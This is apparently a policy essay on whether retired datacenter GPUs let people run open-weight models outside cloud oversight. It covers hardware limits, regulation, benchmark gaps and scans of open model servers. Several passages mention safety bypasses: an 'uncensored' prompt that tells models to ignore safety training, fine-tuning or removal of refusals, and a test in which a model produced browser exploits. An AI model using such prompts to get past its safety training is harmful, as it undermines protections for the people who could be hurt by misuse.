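Machines built from any retired card in the table reach the memory limit long before the speed limit. A rack of 41 MI50s would have to move into a monitored facility even though it computes about as fast as a single H100. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent people from spreading a forbidden training run over many small sites. Because memory determines which models a machine can run and speed mostly determines what it can train, the draft would cover some machines that can run very large models but hardly train anything.

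None of the small machines described so far comes close. The lawyer's server has 1.5 H100-equivalents and 384 GB of GPU memory, and the Lenovo with four V100s has half an H100-equivalent and 128 GB.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly to spare hobbyists. They note that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, that few individuals own so many and that nobody would exceed the limit by accident. Nobody would acquire 81 V100 server modules by accident either, but price is a much weaker barrier for these older cards. At $60 each, 81 V100s cost less than $5,000, and a university lab could afford them even with the servers they need.

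The number also matches the draft's limits on training. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and new training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. V100s have no fast 8-bit format for training, so 128 of them at 30% of their rated speed would take 24 days to reach the first limit and more than six years to reach the second. Rating them as equal to 16 H100s therefore overstates what they can train. The lawyer's twelve cards would take eight and a half months to reach 10²² FLOP, so ordinary fine-tuning would need no approval.

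Enforcement would be difficult at this size. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centers with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips could be quite hard. Governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and whistleblowers. Under the draft, they would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Eight V100s equal 1.01 H100-equivalents, so a sale of two four-card boards would just exceed that threshold.

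A clause on old hardware would probably affect hobbyists more than the cluster limit would. Surplus and decommissioned AI chips would count as working chips until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell their components without permission. That would cut off most of the supply of retired cards from large data centers. People who already owned a few could keep them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from running models whose weights are already public.

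### Laws on conduct and personal data

Fraud, harassment and breaking into other people's computers are crimes whatever software the offender uses and wherever it runs. An online provider may notice an attempt and stop it, but police usually learn of a crime committed with a model on a private machine only after someone has been harmed. They can then seize the computer with a warrant, and its disks may contain the prompts.

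Parts of the EU's AI Act also regulate conduct. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the rules that the EU began to enforce this summer. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI, deepfakes need clear labels, and the Act prohibits systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. A shop with a customer chatbot has the same duty to inform visitors whether it runs the model on its own V100 or rents one online. The duties the Act places on users don't apply to purely personal use, so a hobbyist's private experiments are mostly outside it.

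The Act takes effect in stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for additional prohibitions. Lawmakers this year postponed the rules for the main group of high-risk uses to December 2027. That group includes choosing among job applicants, so a small firm that ranks applications with a local model will have duties under the Act even if it has never trained a model.

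Data protection law also depends on whose information a firm handles. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm needs a legal basis for processing personal data, has to keep the data secure and must normally report a serious leak within 72 hours. If the firm runs the model in its own office, no AI provider receives the data, which simplifies compliance. But the firm alone is then responsible for security, and using an old card whose driver no longer gets fixes could breach its duty to keep the data secure.

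### Sites that host weights

Nearly everyone who owns a local model downloaded it, most often from Hugging Face, the largest site for open-weight models. Such a site can require users to create an account or accept terms before downloading. It can also remove a file, but existing copies remain. It can record who downloaded a model but can't observe what they do with it. The Commission considers the developer who uploads a model to be its provider, not the site that hosts it.

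The developer's license also remains in force after the download. According to TechInformed, the license for Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, permits use, modification and redistribution. Some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue levels must display its branding. These conditions protect Moonshot's business and don't apply to internal use, so they would make no difference to someone who runs the model privately, whatever the purpose.

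### What developers leave out before release

Developers can't supervise a model after release, so their strongest influence over its use on private machines comes from how they train it beforehand. Moonshot, for example, said when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. It kept general programming material. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

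Leaving material out of a model's training data is more durable than training the model to refuse. Someone who removes refusals gets back abilities the model already has, but adding a missing ability requires new data and more training. That takes expertise and computing power, and larger models require more of both.

Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test in which models find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

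| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, since finding a flaw in a program requires understanding it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training. The removal may therefore have affected only the added training, leaving whatever Kimi K3 had already learned.

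Few owners of retired cards could run the model anyway. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take 1,400 GB at four bits and would fill 44 V100s with 32 GB each, before counting the key-value cache. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher on the same test, and the lawyer runs it on twelve V100s, though compression may have lowered its abilities somewhat. One developer's restraint therefore does little to limit what people can do on old cards if another releases a smaller model with similar skills.

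Governments could require all developers to take such care. The EU already requires providers of the most advanced models, including open-weight models with systemic risk, to address cybersecurity risks. China's draft export controls, published a week before Moonshot's announcement, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software vulnerabilities. Depending on how the final version treats open-weight models, it could legally require Chinese developers, whose models many owners of retired cards use, to do what Moonshot did voluntarily.

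## Judging how much retired cards add to AI use outside cloud oversight

The argument that retired cards weaken AI oversight is that anyone can download a capable model and run it on a cheap old card, where no company sees how they use it. As more people do this, the argument goes, the companies that host models can notice or refuse less of what people do with AI.

Each step holds for some machines, including the lawyer's server. How much this matters depends on how good the models they can run are, how many people run them, and what those people would do if data centers shredded their old cards instead of selling them.

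The download step is the easiest to confirm. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main open-weight releases since Meta's LLaMA, four of which came out between February and August 2026. Open models have also improved a lot relative to closed ones. On SemiAnalysis's average of four early benchmarks, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a similar comparison.

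### How far the models trail the frontier

The usual measure of how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones is time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. A model's lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open one, so launch-day figures make open models look slightly closer than they usually are. The leading companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

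We can learn little about retired cards from these figures, because neither model fits on a small machine. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and takes up 550 GB at four bits, and Kimi is more than twice that size. Apart from the lawyer's build and the racks, the largest hobbyist builds described earlier have about 128 GB of memory.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored just above OpenAI's o1, which had been released a little under eight months before. The 32 GB V100 has as much memory as the RTX 5090, so the estimate also applies to the quality of its answers, though not to its speed. Epoch adds that developers are more likely to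 tune small models to specific benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

Later data from the same institute point to the long end of that range. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. The best open-weight models of any size have trailed by an average of four months on this index since January 2026. The hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scored 144.9, while OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind. This figure is rough because the scores have margins of error of several points on each side.

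Machines with 64 to 128 GB probably fall between the two. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025, which fits in 128 GB at about 3.5 bits per parameter, scored 145.8, still below o3, which had come out only three months earlier. The model would lose some accuracy at so few bits, and one model from last year is weak evidence.

### Why the newest tests show a wider gap

Qwen3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, fits on a single P40. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, at about 51 on a nearly identical version of the index. By that measure, the best model for one old card reached GPT-5.4's level about five months later.

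In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped some tests from the index and added harder ones. Tests whose questions or answers are private now make up 60% of it. Qwen3.8 27B now scores 20, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58. The change widened the gap between the leader and the best large open model from 3 points to 12.

Part of the drop may be because open models had learned the public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. But the new tests are also harder, and the leader is newer than GPT-5.4, so training on test questions can't account for the whole drop. The new index is the safer guide to what a private machine can do, because its questions, like real tasks, aren't in any model's training data.

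The table shows model scores on the new index from October to December 2026 and the smallest machine built from retired cards that could hold each model at about four bits per weight.

| Model | Smallest suitable machine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | One 16 GB V100 | 11 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | One P40 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | One P40 | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | One P40 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Twelve 32 GB V100s | 33 |
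| Kimi K3.1 Pro | More than 44 32 GB V100s | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Weights not public | 58 |

The scores for the first two models in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026). Both are mixture-of-experts models of the kind that suits old cards best, but they score well below the two dense models. The extra memory from going from one card to twelve raises the score by 13 points, which still leaves it 25 points below the leader's.

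Performance varies widely between tasks, which can't be seen from a single score. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives results for the two dense models separately. On a test of routine office workflows they got 48% and 53%, against 78% for the best model of any kind. On research-level physics they got 4% and 16%, against 72%. A private machine is therefore much closer to the frontier at routine work than at expert work. The same is presumably true of misuse, since writing thousands of convincing scam messages takes far less skill than work that would challenge a specialist.

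Achieving these good scores also takes a long time on an old card. Qwen3.8 27B generates 110,000 tokens for an average task in the index, most of them presumably reasoning. At the 45 tokens a second that Lon.TV measured on a V100, this would take 41 minutes, and longer as the context fills up. A P40 would need two to three hours. These are hard tasks with many steps, and an ordinary question takes much less time. Benchmark tables don't include generation time, which is part of the capability gap for retired cards.

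The gap in time may shrink even though the old card stays the same. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM 5.2 in about 18 months. GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model from June 2026, scored 51 on the older index, and Qwen3.8 27B passed that score in August. The forecast therefore came true within months on the older tests, but it probably hasn't on the new ones, since GLM 5.3, the next release in the series, scores 32 on them and Qwen3.8 27B scores 20.

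### How many people run models at home

Nobody has published a count of retired cards in private use. The closest substitute is an internet scan for publicly accessible model servers.

*Silent Brothers* reports a scan for computers running Ollama, carried out by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a firm that maps the internet. Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes a setting to open it to the network. Over 293 days, the scan found 175,108 open servers in 130 countries.

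The figure of 175,108 overstates the number of active servers. Of the servers counted, 36% appeared in the scan only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Home internet addresses change, so one computer may also have been counted several times. But the figure is surely far too low as a count of people who run models locally, because a correctly set up private machine doesn't appear in such a scan. The scan also misses people who run llama.cpp directly, as many owners of old cards do.

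SentinelLABS found that 32% of the servers were on the largest cloud companies' networks and 32% were on telecom or residential networks. It couldn't determine the network type for 16% to 19% of them, depending on the method. A cloud company can shut down a server on its own machines, so a server that runs an open-weight model isn't necessarily outside cloud oversight.

The scan recorded models but not GPUs, and its results give no sign that retired cards matter much. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers, and smaller sizes were close behind. Nearly half the servers had models in Q4_K_M, the usual four-bit format. A model of 8 to 14 billion parameters takes 5 to 9 GB in that format, so it fits on an ordinary gaming card and doesn't require a P40.

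China had the largest share of the servers, a little over 30% according to The Hacker News (2026). Beijing had 30% of the Chinese servers, which suggests cloud data centers more than hobbyists' homes, so China's large share may have little to do with the V100 modules that dismantlers sell on Taobao.

The models on these servers were also well behind the best ones available. The three most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which date mostly from 2024. In Epoch AI's table, Llama 3.1 8B scores 19 on a version of the Intelligence Index, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 69 on the same version. The lag figures above describe what a careful owner could run, but many owners evidently download a model once and don't replace it.

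Better sources of hardware data are Hugging Face, which lets users list their GPUs on their profiles, and LocalScore, a benchmark for home machines that records the card with each result. Both depend on volunteers, and enthusiasts with unusual cards are probably the most eager to take part, so the share of V100s there would be too high. A listed V100 could also be one that a university bought new in 2018, not a retired card. A forum poll would have the same problems.

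There is no count of V100s in private hands, but suppose, for illustration, that there were 100,000. Together they would have the 16-bit speed of about 12,600 H100s, or roughly one data center of the size that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can already find. Nvidia shipped more than three million GPUs to data centers in 2023 alone. Retired cards are therefore unlikely to matter as a share of the world's computing power, and if they do matter, it is because of what a few owners do with them.

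### What the owners would do without these cards

The use that retired cards take away from providers is

$$U = N \cdot u \cdot s$$

where *N* is the number of owners, *u* is how much each one uses the machine, and *s* is the share of that use that would otherwise have gone through a company able to see it. The first two are unknown but certainly above zero. The argument turns on *s*, because someone who would otherwise have run the same model on a gaming card was never visible to a provider.

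For small models, *s* must be close to zero. Artificial Analysis describes the 33-billion-parameter Nanbeige model as small enough for a laptop, though the laptop would need plenty of memory. A 24 GB gaming card can hold the model, just as a retired P40 can. The retired card saves its owner a few hundred dollars but doesn't give access to anything new.

Price matters more as the models get bigger. The table uses the prices reported earlier, and its first two figures cover only the cards.

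| Hardware | Memory | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|
| P40, used | 24 GB | $12 |
| V100 (PCIe), used | 32 GB | $22–28 |
| Four V100s in a complete machine | 128 GB | $27 |
| RTX 3090, used | 24 GB | $29–72 |
| DGX Spark, complete | 128 GB | About $49 |
| RTX 5090, new (August 2025) | 32 GB | Up to $78 |

The DGX Spark figure comes from Downing's comparison of three Sparks with the lawyer's server. The comparison is unusually direct because three Sparks and twelve 32 GB V100s both have 384 GB of memory. At that size, retired cards cut the price of running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at home by about half, from nearly $19,000 to under $10,000. Some people would pay the lower price but not the higher one, and theirs is the clearest case of AI use that exists only because of retired cards. There can't be many of them, since the machine also takes several hundred hours of someone's time.

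It is hard to estimate *s* even for one person, such as the lawyer. The lawyer thinks the server can do at least half of the practice's AI work, and some of that would otherwise have gone to commercial models. This suggests a large *s*, but the lawyer also owns two DGX Sparks and might well have used them for the work if the V100s weren't available.

Cheap cards also make it more affordable to serve many people at once. One 32 GB V100 can hold eight simultaneous conversations with a 27-billion-parameter model. Published figures for the 128-card cluster imply that it could serve an eight-billion-parameter model to about 700 people at 30 tokens a second each, and its hardware cost $22,000 to copy in March 2026. The large providers couldn't see a private service of that size, but others could notice it through its customers or its very large electricity bill.

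Instead of using their own hardware, people can rent a GPU and run an open-weight model on it. The rental company knows who paid but usually has no reason to read the prompts, and the US plan to make such companies verify foreign customers has stalled. Someone who switches from a rented GPU to their own V100 therefore escapes little oversight in practice. Switching from ChatGPT or Claude is a bigger change, because their providers look for misuse.

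### What is known about misuse

The best documented misuse of AI involves online services, because their providers keep logs. SentinelLABS notes that the leading providers have reported criminal groups and state-backed hackers using their models for spam, phishing, disinformation and network attacks. Nobody keeps comparable logs for machines at home, so the lack of similar reports about local models is only weak evidence that they aren't misused.

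The scan found that at least 201 of the servers, about one in 900, used a standard "uncensored" prompt that instructs the model to ignore its safety training. The true number is higher because many servers don't expose their prompts. The count is also a poor measure of harm, because someone writing violent fiction might use the same prompt as someone writing threats. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained refusals, and a scan can't detect that.

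Attackers can also target the server's owner. Researchers at the security company GreyNoise set up decoy AI servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). Most of the sessions seem to have been reconnaissance. SentinelLABS warns that attackers could use open servers to produce spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity, and that traffic from a home connection looks trustworthy to other websites. Nearly half the servers in the scan advertised that their models could call tools, which in some setups means running programs or reading files.

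Open servers weaken the case that cheap cards help criminals much. A spammer who needs text in bulk can use someone else's open server for free, and about 5,000 of those in the scan were both capable and available 87% of the time. Buying V100s, finding the right power cables and printing fan ducts takes longer. It would make sense mainly for someone who needs secrecy as well as volume, because an open server's owner might notice the use or keep the prompts.

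Skilled attacks are a more serious concern but have less to do with old cards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The researchers did this as a test, but a criminal could download the same model. GLM 4.7, an earlier model in the series, takes over 200 GB at four bits, so GLM 5.3 is probably too large for a machine with four V100s. The price of a GPU also wouldn't stop someone who can spend $1,000 per attack.

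Epoch also estimates that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, compared with four months in general. If small models take about another six months to catch up with large open ones, skills that appear today in a company's most closely watched model would reach a home machine in about a year. This is a guess based on two averages, and judging by the table of new scores, it could take longer.

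### What society gets from these machines

The privacy that benefits a lawyer or a physics collaboration is the same lack of visibility that advocates of oversight consider a loss. Any rule that let providers or governments see what runs on private machines would also expose the lawyer's client files.

There is also a strong case for using retired cards in independent safety research. Researchers studying how a model represents a lie, or how training changes its refusals, have to read and alter its internal numbers, which companies selling access to closed models generally don't allow. An eight-billion-parameter model is enough for much of this work, and a V100, which a researcher can buy without a grant, can hold one at 16 bits. Retired cards are also useful for teaching, because a student can break the whole installation on a $200 card without doing much damage.

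A local model also keeps working when its developer raises prices, withdraws the model or blocks a country. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people who needed control more than the best model. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal.

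But those benefits come from open weights, and neither depends on a retired card. The cassava model runs on the phone itself. If retired cards add almost nothing to misuse because people can use gaming cards and Macs instead, they add almost nothing to most of the benefits for the same reason. People on both sides of this debate tend to apply that reasoning only to the half of the argument they dislike.

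Cheap hardware should help legitimate users with little money more than it helps well-funded criminals. Saving a few thousand dollars matters more to a small college department that might otherwise have no shared machine than to a profitable fraud operation that is more likely to go ahead anyway. This argument doesn't cover malicious users with little money, who gain as much as students do, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

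### What this means for the policy debate

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), write that cheaper AI lets more people reach a given level of capability and lets those who already spend the most reach a higher one. The biggest developers therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives them and governments some time to prepare before the capabilities spread. Retired cards fit this account well, since a V100 that has lost over 99% of its price widens access, but the company that sold it now uses much faster hardware.

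The lead helps only if somebody uses it. Six months is enough to fix a known software flaw if the people running the software install the fix, but it is much too short to change how banks verify their customers or to retrain a police force. For harms that depend more on volume than on skill, a lead at the frontier may not help at all, because the models on old cards are already good enough to cause them.

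In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain that governments might regulate AI through its hardware because large clusters are easy to detect, only a few companies make the chips, and sellers can refuse to supply them. They recognize that little of this works for small machines, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. That seems right on the evidence here, because a rule that covered four V100s would also have to cover many gaming PCs and would be nearly impossible to enforce.

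A fixed hardware exemption covers more capable models every year. The same 24 GB P40 that struggled with LLaMA in 2023 can now hold a model that, on the older index, matches a leading commercial model from five months before. An exemption that made sense for the models of 2024 could look careless in 2028. Lowering the limit would not be enough by itself, because the added capability comes from better models running on the same hardware, and only the models' developers can do much about that.

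In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues against using training compute to judge risk. The relationship between the two is uncertain and shifts quickly, she writes, because better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. Epoch AI's figures support this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which runs on four P40s, scores at least 14 points higher than GPT-4 on the capability index, and it was trained with less than a quarter of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4.

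Defenders of thresholds can point to the same table. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 within two days of each other. Epoch's speculative estimate is that GPT-5 used 13 times as much training compute, and GPT-5 scored 9 points higher. So at any one time, compute still helps identify the models that most need testing, which is all a first filter has to do. The threshold has to be updated as the technology changes. The dispute matters less for retired cards, since their owners rarely train large models.

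Defenders of open weights say that wide access is itself a safeguard. Mozilla compares AI to the early web, when one company tried to control how people reached it, and wants AI to have many owners rather than a few companies that rent it out. Lambert's (2026) *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* calls Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* one of the clearest statements of Meta's reasons for supporting open models. On security, Zuckerberg argues that if everyone has similar models, large institutions with far more computing power can hold small bad actors in check. The hardware figures support this, since a criminal with twelve V100s has only the speed of one and a half H100s.

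However, developers can't recall a model once they release it, so downloaded copies keep any dangerous flaw. Zuckerberg's argument also applies better to some harms than to others. A bank can use its computers to screen for fraudulent payments, but no amount of computing power at a large institution protects someone from a stalker with a private machine.

Both camps could accept SentinelLABS's conclusion that responsibility for running the models has spread across thousands of homes and server closets, but nearly all of them depend on a few model families from a handful of developers. Even without access to the machines, oversight can still reach those developers before they publish. Moonshot made a modest attempt at this when it removed cyberattack material. The US government debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla, so for now developers largely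 make such choices themselves.

Commercial pressure may do more than regulation to determine how much local models matter. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in areas where they can train directly on user feedback, which they don't get from people running llama.cpp. It also predicts that open models will do well in repetitive automation, measured by their share of the market for hosted models. If that is right, much of the growth in open-weight use will happen on companies' servers, where someone could still monitor it, and home use of retired cards such as the V100 will remain a small part of the total.
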